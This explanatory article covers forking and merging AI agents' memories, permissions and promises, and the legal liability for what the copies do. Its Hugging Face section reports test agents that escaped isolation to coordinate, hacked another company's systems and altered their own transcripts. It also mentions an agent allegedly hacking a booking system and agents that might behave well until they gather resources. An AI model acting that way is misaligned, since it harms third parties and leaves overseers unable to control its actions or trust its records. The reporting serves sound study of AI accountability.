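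This method works worst when a fork copies the full context. If A and B both start with all of the morning's messages, everything they write while those messages remain in context descends from every one of them. Deleting one customer's address could then erase most of the afternoon's notes in both copies, while a filtered copy that never contained the address would lose nothing.

The security guarantee also assumes that nobody obtained the master key before the deletion. If the fork or a checkpoint duplicated that key, the duplicate could still unlock the deleted entries. The wholesaler should keep the key outside the agents' state, so that one deletion affects every copy of the agent. It must also remove the deleted text from the contexts of running agents, because encryption in the store doesn't affect what they have already read. Even then, the information may survive in a message that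 someone sent outside the system, or in another entry if the customer gave the address twice.

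## Merging the memories and state of copies

By 5:00 the wholesaler no longer needs two purchasing agents and wants to continue with one that knows what both A and B did. It could keep A and delete B, but B has made sales and promises that still matter. It could also paste B's notes into A's, but then the agent would have two versions of many entries and no way to tell which are out of date. A more careful merge takes five steps:

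1. Pause both copies and find the last state they had in common, which is the noon checkpoint.
2. List what each copy has changed since then.
3. Combine the changes that are compatible.
4. Settle each real conflict by a rule chosen in advance, or send it to a person.
5. Keep both histories, so that someone can check or undo the merge.

### Three-way merge

Programmers have the same problem when two of them edit one file. Git, the program most of them use to keep track of versions, solves it with a three-way merge, which compares both edited versions with the version they started from. If only one side changed something, Git takes that change. If both made the same change, Git makes it once. If they made different changes in the same place, Git reports a conflict. Applied to the copies' notes about a supplier called North, these rules give:

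| Entry | At noon | A at 5:00 | B at 5:00 | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a box | $8 | $9 | $8 | $9 |
| Delivery day | Tuesday | Tuesday | Thursday | Thursday |
| Discount code | On file | Deleted | On file | Deleted |
| Payment terms | 30 days | 45 days | 60 days | Conflict |

Without the noon version, the runtime couldn't determine whether $9 or $8 was the new price. It also couldn't determine whether A had deleted the discount code or B had added it. If B started with a filtered copy of the memory, the runtime must compare B's notes with that filtered copy, or it will treat the filtered-out entries as ones B deleted.

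A merge can also be wrong even when it produces no conflicts. Suppose A notes that North has stopped making a certain box, while B adds a task to order 200 of them on Friday. These are separate entries, so the merge keeps both, and the merged agent plans to order a box that North no longer makes.

Whether Git detects a contradiction depends on how the agent arranges its files. In *GitOfThoughts*, Shekar, H S and Krishnan (2026) had two programs store lessons on different subjects, then merged the results without conflicts. When they planted five contradictory lessons, Git reported all five, while simply joining the two memories revealed none. Git detected them only because each topic had its own file. If the software names each file after a hash of its contents, two contradictory lessons go into different files and Git keeps both without reporting a conflict. The lessons were placeholders,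 and Shekar and colleagues have not yet tested whether a merged memory makes an agent more accurate. They expect little or no gain, because in their other experiments stored lessons helped only when a new problem was nearly identical to an old one.

### Version vectors

The runtime has to merge two versions of a note only when they are concurrent, meaning that copies A and B each edited the note without having seen the other's edits. If B edited the note after receiving A's latest version, B's version replaces A's. Clock times don't distinguish these cases, because B may edit the note at 2:00 without having seen what A wrote at 1:30.

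A version vector does distinguish them. It is a list of counters, one for each copy, stored with the note. Each copy adds one to its own counter whenever it edits the note. At noon the list is (0, 0), with A's counter first. Three edits by A make A's list (3, 0), and two edits by B make B's list (0, 2). One version follows another if none of its counters is lower and at least one is higher. Neither version here follows the other, so they are concurrent.

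The merged version takes the higher number in each position, which gives (3, 2), so it comes after both versions. If B receives this version and edits it again, the list becomes (3, 3). A, still at (3, 0), can then adopt B's version without another merge.

The counters work only if each copy has its own identifier. If A and B both kept the identifier buyer-17, they would use the same counter. A's version would carry the number 3 and B's the number 2, so A's would seem to follow B's and the runtime would discard B's edits. Restoring a checkpoint can cause a similar error, because the restored copy reuses numbers it has already given to other edits. It therefore needs a new counter, just as it needs fresh random numbers.

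### Stock counts and replicated data types

If A and B had used one shared stock record all afternoon, there would be nothing to merge. Suppose instead that the connection failed and each worked from its own record of 100 units. A sells 30 and records 70. B sells 20 and records 80. A three-way merge reports a conflict because both copies changed the figure. Some systems avoid conflicts by keeping the last value written, but that gives 70 or 80, depending on who wrote last, and loses the other copy's sales. The warehouse holds 50 units. To get the right figure, the runtime has to combine the changes instead of choosing between the results:

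100 − 30 − 20 = 50.

Adding up changes is risky if messages can arrive twice. If A reports its sale of 30 units, gets no reply and reports it again, the runtime could subtract 60. A conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT, avoids this by storing data so that copies which have received the same updates always reach the same state, even if the updates arrive in different orders or more than once.

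For the stock record, each copy could keep a running total of its own sales. A's record is then (30, 0) and B's is (0, 20). To merge them, the runtime takes the larger figure in each position, which gives (30, 20), and subtracts both from 100. Receiving A's record a second time changes nothing, because the larger of 30 and 30 is still 30. Sets of log entries are even simpler to merge, because the runtime only has to keep one copy of every entry that appears in either log.

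A CRDT guarantees that the copies agree, but they may agree on a state that breaks a rule. If A sells 70 units and B sells 60, each has enough stock according to its own record, but after the merge both show −30. The count is correct, because the wholesaler has sold 30 units it doesn't have. Changing the merge rule to stop the figure at zero would only hide the shortage. The wholesaler has to prevent it before the sales happen, for example by letting each copy sell 50 units and making it ask for part of the other's share when it runs out.

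### Why two copies are not two witnesses

Facts and beliefs need to be merged differently from stock counts, because the copies share many beliefs formed before the fork. Suppose the source agent spent the morning trying to find out whether North was about to raise its prices, starting from even odds, or 1 to 1. The strength of a piece of evidence is how many times more likely it is if the claim is true than if it is false. Before the fork, the source agent found an email from a competitor with a strength of 4. After the fork, A found evidence with a strength of 2 and B found different evidence with a strength of 3.

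A's odds are now 1 × 4 × 2 = 8 to 1, and B's are 1 × 4 × 3 = 12 to 1. If the merged agent treats A and B as independent witnesses and multiplies their odds, it gets 96 to 1. That counts the email twice. Counting each piece of evidence once gives

1 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 to 1.

The agent can get the same answer by dividing out the odds at the fork, which both copies inherited:

merged odds = (A's odds × B's odds) ÷ odds at the fork = (8 × 12) ÷ 4 = 24.

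Counting the email twice makes the agent think it has a 1 in 97 chance of being wrong, when the real chance is 1 in 25. The error grows with the number of copies. If ten copies learned nothing after the fork, multiplying their odds would turn one email with a strength of 4 into odds of over a million to one.

The figure of 24 assumes that once we know whether North is about to raise its prices, A's later evidence makes B's neither more nor less likely. The assumption fails if both copies read the same trade newsletter at 3:00, or if B heard its news from A. It can also fail when they read different documents, because they use the same model and may misread them in the same way.

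Agents rarely store odds, but they can make the same mistake in words when they treat two notes based on one email as confirming each other. The runtime can check for this using the source recorded with each entry.

### Belief merging

Logicians have also studied how to combine sources that contradict each other. Starting in the late 1990s, Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez developed a theory of belief merging in which the merged beliefs must satisfy a fixed constraint and otherwise stay as close as possible to the sources' beliefs. One way to measure closeness is to count how many yes-or-no statements would have to change.

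Suppose the wholesaler knows that exactly one of two suppliers, North and South, makes a certain box. A believes that North makes it, and B believes that South does. The constraint leaves two possibilities:

| Possibility | Changes to A's belief | Changes to B's belief | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only North makes the box | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only South makes the box | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The totals are equal, so the merged agent should believe that either North or South makes the box, without choosing between them. Believing that both make it would break the constraint, and dropping both beliefs would lose the information that A and B agree on.

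Suppose A forks again before the merge and its new copy learns nothing. Two agents now believe that North makes the box, so the total for North stays at 1 while the total for South rises to 2. North wins without any new evidence. Konieczny and Pino Pérez call methods like this majority methods, because a view prevails if enough sources repeat it. A method that looks at the largest change to any one source's belief would still give a tie, since each possibility requires at most one change from any source. That protects the wholesaler from repeated copies, but it also ignores how many independent sources agree. If five customers separately reported buying the box from North, the agent should give their agreement some weight, so it has to count independent sources rather than the agents that report them.

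### How agent software merges memories

Several recent systems let agents merge branches, but few of their developers have tested the merging. *AgentGit* (Li, Ping and colleagues, 2025) adds checkpoints and branches to LangGraph, a framework for building agents. Each new branch inherits the whole saved state, including the conversation and the record of tool calls. Users can later combine the results of several branches. Li and colleagues say this process resembles Git's and detects and resolves conflicts, but they do not explain how it resolves them. In their experiment, agents summarised research papers using different combinations of prompts. AgentGit finished faster than three other frameworks because it could reuse completed steps, but the experiment did not involve merging branches.

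*Git Context Controller* describes another system that merges branches of memory. The paper reports that agents with the full system solved over 80 per cent of the real programming tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, but this figure doesn't show how much merging contributed.

Letta, a company that makes software for agents with long-term memory, stores each agent's memory as files under Git. Its *Context Repositories* describes how several subagents can work on the memory at once, each in a separate working copy of the files, while Git merges their changes and handles conflicts. When a user sets up a new agent, for example, subagents can each read part of the user's old Claude Code or Codex conversations and merge what they learn into the main memory. Another subagent reviews recent conversations in the background and merges its notes automatically. Letta doesn't report how often these merges lose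 or contradict information. Its subagents also have an easier job than A and B, because they only write notes and don't sell the same stock.

Git merges all text the same way, but different kinds of memory may need different rules. The Python package agmem, which has commands like Git's, appends records of events, consolidates facts, and prefers the newer version of task instructions. Appending suits the wholesaler's sales log, but preferring newer instructions could be dangerous, because B's newest instructions might have come from a malicious email.

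*MELD* offers a more detailed procedure for facts. Lovén, Sauvola and colleagues (2026), in *MELD*, designed it for agents with separate memories, so it compares each incoming claim with what the receiving agent already holds, not with a common past. It checks whether the claims are identical, how similar they are in meaning, and whether a language-processing program finds that one contradicts the other. There are five possible outcomes. In the developers' example, an agent already holds the claim that European customer data "must be retained for seven years":

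| Incoming claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The same European rule in other words | Merge, keeping the new wording as a duplicate |
| The same rule for the United States | Link the two but keep them separate |
| European data must be deleted after two years | Record a conflict and keep both |
| Something on a new subject | Add it |
| A claim that is stale or that someone has overruled | Reject it |

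MELD checks for contradictions before it checks for duplicates, so that it doesn't merge claims that have similar wording but opposite meanings. In tests, it wrongly merged 1.3 per cent of the candidate pairs. Retrieval from the merged memory was about as complete as retrieval from one central store.

MELD also uses a CRDT to track whether each claim is active, deprecated, overruled or revoked, in that order. If two agents record different statuses, they adopt the one later in the list. When the network connection between agents was cut and then restored, all agents reached the same status in all 30 trials, compared with 11 of 30 when they kept the last value written. But Lovén and colleagues stress that agreement about a claim's status does not make the claim true. Two contradictory claims can both stay active until someone with the right authority overrules one.

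### Should a merge keep conflicts or settle them?

The simplest way to settle a conflict is a fixed order of preference. In *Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026), the agent prefers a team's memory to an individual's, then a valid entry to an outdated one, and then the most recently updated entry. For North's payment terms, A and B are equals and neither entry is known to be outdated, so the agent would choose the one updated most recently. That would be a guess, since North may have offered A 45 days for boxes and B 60 days for labels.

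*StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026) keeps the conflict visible instead. It records every claim, correction and decision as a permanent entry in a log, and merges two branches by keeping all the entries from both logs. If one branch records a deadline of 25 March and the other 26 March, the agent sees both dates marked as a conflict. It can choose one for the task at hand or decline to choose, and the log stays the same either way.

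In tests on 282 questions about conflicting facts, a memory that kept only the latest value answered 97.5 per cent correctly, and so did StateFuse when it had to pick an answer. The latest value was usually right, which favours the simple rule of keeping only that value. When StateFuse declined to answer in unclear cases, its accuracy fell to 64.9 per cent, while wrong answers fell only from 2.5 to 2.1 per cent, a difference of about one question.

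Caution worked much better when the agent could check the facts before acting. In 50 artificial tasks that allowed this, the cautious version succeeded every time. The version that remembered only the latest value succeeded in 60 per cent and acted confidently on a wrong value in the rest. A plain list of all the values did as well as StateFuse, so the benefit came from keeping the conflicting values and checking them, not from the format. The wholesaler can check North's terms with one email, so its merged agent should keep both figures and ask.

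StateFuse, by Volkov and colleagues, lets an agent retract a claim by its content as well as by its entry number, so that the retraction also covers matching claims that arrive later. This is useful after a fork. If A learns that the new bank details for a supplier are fraudulent and deletes only its own entry, a merge could bring the details back from B's notes. Retraction by content worked in all 13 correction tasks, while retraction by entry number worked in 10. The rule seems too strong for facts that can become true again. If A retracts a price of $8 and North later returns to that price, the old retraction would suppress the new entry.

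Both approaches depend on someone finding the conflict. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026) points out that when separate agents hold the two claims, each must retrieve and report its own before any model can compare them. A merged agent that requests short summaries from A's and B's memories may never learn that they conflict. Some conflicts have no single right answer and are best left to a person. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) presents a benchmark of such conflicts. *GitLake* (2026), which describes a system for branching and merging company data, recommends the merge as a natural point for people to review agents' changes.

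### Promises and permissions after a merge

When copies' records disagree, the merged agent can doubt a fact, but the disagreement doesn't release it from a promise. Zheng and colleagues' checker tests whether a merge could lead to forbidden tool actions. They also require the runtime to account for every result the task required before the merge. Each result must still be required, already be complete, or have been removed with permission from the authority that required it. The same rule works for debts if the permission has to come from the creditor.

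Their system allows two kinds of merge. The first selects one of two alternative branches, and the runtime permits it only while the other branch has made no recorded progress. The second joins two branches that ran side by side. Both branches keep their unfinished work and must complete it before the steps after the merge can begin. The wholesaler needs the second kind, because A and B have both been trading all afternoon.

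Suppose A had a budget of $2,000 and spent $900, while B had $1,800 and spent $700. The merged agent should then start with the following:

| Item | A at 5:00 | B at 5:00 | Merged agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning's promise to pay $800 | Open | Open | One debt of $800 |
| Promises made after noon | Deliver 10 units to a café | Pay a haulier $150 | Both promises |
| Money left | $1,100 | $1,100 | $2,200, with $800 reserved for the supplier |
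| Approval for a $600 refund | Used | Never held | Used |

The $800 counts once because both entries record the same promise. The two later promises count separately, and would even if they were for the same amount. The money left is the sum of the unspent shares, and the wholesaler can check it against the original limit: $5,000 − $1,200 − $900 − $700 = $2,200. If the copies had drawn on one shared counter, each would report the same $2,200, and adding the two figures would count that money twice.

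Copies can make incompatible promises. Suppose A promised North at 2:00 to buy boxes from nobody else until December, and B promised South at 3:00 to buy 200 boxes. Both promises probably bind the wholesaler, so deleting one from the task list would only hide the breach. Someone at the wholesaler has to ask one supplier for a release or decide which promise to break.

Permissions need the opposite treatment from promises. If the merged agent received every permission that either copy held, forking and then merging could combine permissions that the wholesaler had deliberately kept separate. Giving it only the permissions that both copies held would be safe but often useless. If A may order from suppliers 1 to 5 and B from suppliers 4 to 8, the merged agent could deal only with suppliers 4 and 5, and it couldn't pay for goods that A had ordered from supplier 2.

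The wholesaler should instead revoke both copies' credentials and issue the merged agent a new one that covers the open promises and the remaining work. The merged agent's permissions should be no broader than the source agent's unless a person approves more. Permissions withdrawn from either copy should stay withdrawn. If the wholesaler stopped A at 3:00 from ordering from supplier 4 because of suspected fraud, the merged agent must not regain that permission through B's older one. The lineage record should show the merged agent as a new agent with two parents, so that its later acts don't appear under either copy's name.

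New credentials are not enough to prevent a leak if the copies knew different secrets. If only A could read a confidential price list and only B could send email outside the company, a merged agent with both memories and B's permissions could email the prices to a competitor. The wholesaler has to leave the list out of the merged memory or block the merged agent from sending email outside the company.

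## Who is liable for what a forked agent did

Merging A and B at 5:00 doesn't settle complaints about what they did earlier. Suppose the customer whom the source agent overcharged by $300 asks for the money back, and a second customer complains that B overcharged them by $200 at 2:30. For each complaint, the wholesaler has to find out which agent made the charge, decide who owes the refund, and correct every agent that could make the same mistake.

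| | The $300 overcharge, the day before the fork | The $200 overcharge, at 2:30 |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted | The source agent | B |
| Who owes the money | The wholesaler | The wholesaler |
| Which agents need correcting | A, B and any agent with the same fault | Depends on where B got the wrong price |

The lineage record and the payment logs show which agent acted, but the customers don't need to know this to get their money back. Each customer overpaid the wholesaler. The wholesaler has to return the difference whether it was running one agent or fifty, just as a shop has to refund an overpayment even if it doesn't know which cashier took it.

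Which copy acted does affect who pays if the copies work for different principals. Suppose the wholesaler had licensed B to a retailer at noon, and B made the 2:30 sale on the retailer's behalf. The retailer would owe the $200, and the wholesaler would still owe the $300. If both overcharges came from a note the source agent wrote, the wholesaler would also have to warn the retailer, because B still has the note.

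### Correcting every copy that carries the fault

Suppose the source agent had noted that delivery costs $10 per box, when it costs $10 per order. A customer who bought 31 boxes would have paid $310 for delivery instead of $10, which is the $300 overcharge. Both A and B inherited the note, so A needs correcting even if it hasn't overcharged anyone yet. The noon checkpoint needs correcting too, because an agent restored from it next week would otherwise charge per box again.

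B's overcharge could come from the same note if the second customer bought 21 boxes. But B might have misread a price list at 1:30, in which case A is unaffected. The wholesaler has to find the fault before it knows how much it has to correct.

| Where the fault is | Which agents carry it | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| A note from before the fork | A, B, the merged agent, and any restored from a checkpoint with the note | The wholesaler |
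| A note that B wrote after the fork | B, any copies of B, and the merged agent | The wholesaler |
| The instructions or tools for purchasing agents | Every agent that uses them | The wholesaler or its software supplier |
| The language model | Every agent that uses the model, at any company | The model's developer |

The wholesaler can check by starting a test agent from the noon checkpoint, without access to real payments, and giving it B's order. It should repeat the test because a language model's answers vary. If 6 of 20 test agents overcharge, the fault was already there at noon. If none does, B probably acquired the fault later, but a fault that occurs in 1 run out of 50 has about a two-thirds chance of not appearing in 20 runs.

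Faults in the model itself are harder to investigate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has called for independent inquiries into the root causes of agents' misbehaviour. According to the news site The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts and search the training data for similar incidents. They might also remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. A wholesaler can do none of this with another company's model, so it can only report the fault, restrict what its agents may do, or switch models.

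### When the principal has to pay

The customers can recover the overpayments without much legal argument. It is harder to recover for further harm, such as a missed rent payment, or for harm to someone who had no contract with the wholesaler.

If a human clerk had caused the harm, the wholesaler would often have to pay even if it had hired and supervised the clerk carefully. This rule, called *respondeat superior*, covers only wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Arbel and colleagues cite a California case in which the court refused to hold a hospital liable for an employee's sexual assault because the assault was outside the scope of the job. An employer may still be liable for its own carelessness in choosing or supervising the employee.

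It is unclear whether this rule can apply to an AI agent. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that an employer is liable under it only if the employee has committed a tort, a breach of a legal duty. An AI agent is not a legal person and has no legal duties to breach. Courts could ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law, but O'Keefe expects this comparison to become strained as agents copy themselves, delegate to their copies and erase their own memories. He would prefer the law to give agents duties without necessarily giving them rights. Courts could then develop rules for when several instances of a model count as the same actor.

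Until the law changes, courts will mostly treat the agent as a tool and ask what its user did wrong. Someone harmed by a careful company's agent could therefore be worse off than someone harmed by one of the company's clerks. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes the central dispute as whether companies should be strictly liable for harm their agents cause, or only when they failed to take reasonable precautions. In one example, an Australian asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class.

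If liability depends on carelessness, a fork can make carelessness easier to prove. If the wholesaler knew about the $300 overcharge at 11:00 and forked the agent at noon without correcting the note, it would have trouble arguing that it took reasonable care to prevent B's overcharge.

Laws against hacking usually require intent, a requirement that is hard to apply when no person chose to break in. Law firms cited in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* say no court has yet decided how to establish intent under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when a program breaks in without a person directing it. On 5 August 2026, an appeals court found Amazon unlikely to succeed in its claim under that law against the AI company Perplexity, but Perplexity's agents were acting for human users. The law firm Mishcon de Reya identifies a possible gap in the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 and asks whether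 releasing a dangerous system carelessly or recklessly should be an offence.

A California law, AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. So the wholesaler could not defend itself by saying that B had acted on its own. It could still argue that B didn't cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another company was at fault. AB 316 creates no new right to compensation, so the customer still has to prove a breach of contract, carelessness or some other ground for liability.

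### Product liability in the European Union

The company that made the agent's software may be liable, as well as the company that used it. Under the European Union's Directive 2024/2853, people can claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving carelessness, and software, including AI systems, counts as a product. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and the new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date. An injured person sues under national law, and if a state misses the deadline, they generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company.

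The directive wouldn't help with either overcharge, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It could apply if a defect in the software made the agent send a customer the wrong cleaning chemical, which injured them. The customer could ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, such as its records of how the agent works. If the manufacturer refused, the court would presume the product was defective unless the manufacturer proved otherwise.

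The directive has no rule for forks. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as its manufacturer. Simply running a second copy probably wouldn't count as a modification. It is less clear whether giving the copy new tools or different memories would.

### Dividing the blame among several firms

Agents from different companies increasingly work together, and they can cause harm that none of them would have caused alone. Suppose B asks another firm's agent to plan a delivery, and that agent gets its road data from a third firm's agent. B gives the weight of the goods, but the planning agent assumes this includes the lorry. The map agent supplies a weight limit for a private bridge without saying that the limit is out of date. The lorry does $10,000 of damage to the bridge.

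Srinivasan, in a blog post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, explains why existing rules fit such cases poorly. The law on defective components assumes that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance, but here one agent chose another while the job was running. A principal's liability depends on what it authorised, and the wholesaler may not know that the map agent was involved. A court could treat the three firms as joint wrongdoers, but to divide the blame it would need a record of what each agent told the next, which most such systems don't keep.

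Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log entry whenever one agent hands work to another, with the agent's identity, its instructions, its output and its developer. If A and B hired different outside agents, the log would also have to show which copy did the hiring. Legislators would then need to choose how to divide liability. Suppose a court found B's side 50 per cent to blame, the planning firm 30 per cent and the map firm 20 per cent, and the map firm was bankrupt:

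| Rule | What the bridge's owner can recover |
|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $10,000 from either solvent firm, which can then seek a contribution from the other |
| Proportional fault | $5,000 from B's side and $3,000 from the planning firm |
| Presumption against the developer of the agent that organised the work | $10,000 from B's developer, unless it shows that others should pay |

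Joint liability protects the owner best, because the solvent firms cover the bankrupt firm's share. The EU directive applies it when several companies are liable for the same damage. Joint liability could be harsh on a small firm whose agent made a minor error, especially if nobody kept the records the firm would need to recover money from the others.

Srinivasan also objects that AB 316 doesn't specify which of the three companies loses the defence of autonomy. Under the law's wording, all three seem to lose it, since each developed or used an AI system that allegedly contributed to the harm. But each can still blame the other two, and AB 316 doesn't set out how a court should divide the damages.

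### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

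OpenAI started the agents separately, so they were not forks of one running agent. They ran on several models, though some had identical tasks. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agent that created the message board was running out of computing budget and handed its accumulated work to a successor with more resources. The successor then assigned jobs to other agents. An investigator looking for "the agent in charge" would therefore have to name different agents at different times.

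The agents' own records were not fully reliable either. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, though only on a small scale. The investigators could still follow many individual agents because OpenAI gave them over a thousand transcripts.

No one has tried to hold an individual agent liable, and the legal claims so far are against OpenAI. Hugging Face chose not to sue and instead asked for $100 million worth of computing resources, according to Playtech.ro's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena in August (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which was not a victim of the attack, sued OpenAI in California. It wants a court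 to order OpenAI to keep its technology out of other people's computers. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists the defendants as OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 parties whom the state may name later. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. According to the complaint, OpenAI itself told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents have not all been confirmed as cyberattacks.

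OpenAI had written in August that agents could now "take dangerous actions that no human directed", according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). California alleges that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in an insecure environment and that the attack was foreseeable. Neither allegation requires that anyone directed the agents. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had admitted not monitoring its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. OpenAI responded to the suit by saying that California was singling it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified. No court has ruled on these claims.

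The number of agents could still affect the penalty. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Each defendant would owe $2,500 if a court treated the attack as one violation, or $1.75 million if it counted one violation for each of 700 agents. A court might instead count victims, intrusions or misleading statements.

While the attack was growing, 533 agents were active on the message board, and over 90 per cent of them quickly joined it. They ran on more than one model, so correcting the agent that started the board, or even its model, would probably not have been enough. OpenAI says it has strengthened safeguards across its research systems and is reviewing its models' activity more broadly.

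### Thin and thick identity

The lawsuits can proceed without naming an agent because everyone knows whose agents they were. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel and colleagues consider a future in which people often don't know whose agent acted, and in which holding people liable doesn't always prevent harm. They distinguish two problems, which they call thin and thick identity.

Solving thin identity means connecting each AI action to the person or organisation behind it, much as banks must check who their customers are. Making that connection is difficult if an agent gives a false name, works through other agents or disappears after the job. Users who fear being sued also have a reason to make it more difficult.

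Thick identity concerns the agents themselves. Arbel and colleagues compare an AI's user to Walmart when an employee commits murder. Walmart may deserve blame if it encouraged the crime or could easily have prevented it, but it can't watch every employee constantly. The law therefore also punishes the employee, who controls whether the murder happens. They argue that the law should likewise give AI agents reasons to avoid harm that their users could not have foreseen. They claim only that an agent pursuing a goal will avoid actions that make the goal harder to reach, not that agents are conscious or deserve punishment.

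Such penalties work only if they affect the right agents. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's crimes won't deter Betty. But if both are satisfied as long as one of them succeeds, punishing one won't deter them, and Anna might even confess to protect Betty. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

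The same reasoning applies to copies. If A and B both want the wholesaler's orders filled and don't care which of them does it, deleting B for misconduct won't deter them as long as A can keep filling orders. If B wants to fill the orders itself, deleting it would be a penalty, but threatening to delete A wouldn't affect it.

The Hugging Face agents don't fit neatly into either category. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which suggests a shared goal. Others did so only under pressure, and cooperation sometimes broke down into conflict.

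### A-corps

Arbel and colleagues propose solving both problems with the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. A public register would list its owners and the cryptographic keys its agents use.

One agent would hold a master key and could issue narrower credentials to others. If the purchasing agent ran an A-corp for the wholesaler, it could give A and B separate credentials at noon. When B overcharged a customer, the A-corp would owe the $200, and the register would identify the wholesaler as its owner. The A-corp couldn't argue that B had exceeded its role, because the law would treat any act under a valid credential as the A-corp's own. A court could therefore settle who owes the money without deciding whether A and B are one agent or two.

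This would solve the thin problem. For the thick problem, Arbel and colleagues rely on what they call the resource constraint thesis, and expect agents to sort themselves into groups with common goals:

1. An agent needs resources for almost any goal, including money, permissions and computing power.
2. The A-corp holds these resources, and a court can take them away if the A-corp causes harm.
3. The agent with the master key therefore has a reason to give broad powers only to agents that share its goals, and narrow powers to the rest.
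4. An A-corp that trusts the wrong agents loses its money and closes.
5. The A-corps that survive mostly act as units with consistent goals, so the law can influence them through their assets.

In one example, a copy of Claude has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul and another has instructions to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the master key, it might let the other compare taxi prices but not buy tickets. It could extend these powers as it learned whether the other copy would cooperate. An exact copy with the same instructions might deserve more trust, but not if each is trying to book the flight itself. Any money the new copy spends is also no longer available to the first.

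This is an economic argument, and no A-corps exist yet to test it on. Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation that lets readers change the legal penalties and see how language models respond. The simulation can show that models react to a described penalty, but not that groups of agents would protect a company's assets for years. The wholesaler's agent also has little reason to care about next year's budget if its task ends at 5:00.

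The proposal would add little in the wholesaler's case, since the wholesaler is already a legal person with a name and assets. It would matter more when a victim can't find the principal, or when the principal had no practical way to prevent the harm.

### Objections to A-corps

An owner could give an A-corp too little money to pay for the harm it might cause. Arbel and colleagues want owners to have limited liability by default, so, like shareholders, they would normally lose no more than they invested. The bridge's owner would normally recover only $500 of its $10,000 if it sued an A-corp that had $500. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already make owners pay personally if they gave a company inadequate funds, mixed its money with their own or used it to hide fraud. Owners would also be liable for harm they ordered or carelessly caused. If these rules proved too weak, the law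 could expand them or abolish limited liability for A-corps.

The reply is reasonable for large claims, but a customer who has lost $300 is unlikely to pay a lawyer to prove that an A-corp had too little money. Underfunding also weakens the argument about incentives, because an A-corp with very little money has almost nothing to lose. Business partners could refuse to deal with an underfunded A-corp, as Arbel and colleagues suggest, but the bridge's owner had no such choice. A minimum amount of capital or compulsory insurance would protect strangers better.

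An owner could also start a new A-corp for every copy, so that each company had few assets for a victim to claim. Arbel and colleagues think owners would be discouraged by the cost of registering and funding so many companies and the inconvenience of dividing work among them. But the strength of that deterrent depends on the registration fee. Nobody would pay $1,000 to register a company for a copy that runs for an afternoon, but many people might pay $1.

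Owners can also conceal themselves, since many US states let people form a limited liability company without disclosing who owns it. An A-corp would have to disclose its human owners, and a change of ownership would take effect only once the public register recorded it. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require agents that act in public to belong to a registered A-corp, and would penalise businesses that fail to check. This would make anonymous agents less useful. A fraudster could still pay someone else to sign the registration form, so the register would need a way to verify names.

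Agents might also get resources without an A-corp, by stealing them or buying from sellers who ask no questions. Arbel and colleagues accept that some sellers prefer not to know, which is one reason they want legal duties as well as market pressure. They argue that an agent outside the system would have trouble buying computing power because a seller would have no enforceable contract with it. But the Hugging Face agents gained access to another company's systems without owning or buying anything.

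Other critics object to giving AI agents companies at all. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for a ban on companies run by algorithms, which he expects to be useful mainly for crime. An agent might also behave well until it had gathered enough resources to cause serious harm. Arbel and colleagues reply that agents will seek resources anyway, and that courts can seize assets they know about. Another worry is that A-corps could come to control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues answer that governments could tax A-corps and ban them from critical industries. This assumes that governments would still be willing and able to act against companies their economies depended on.

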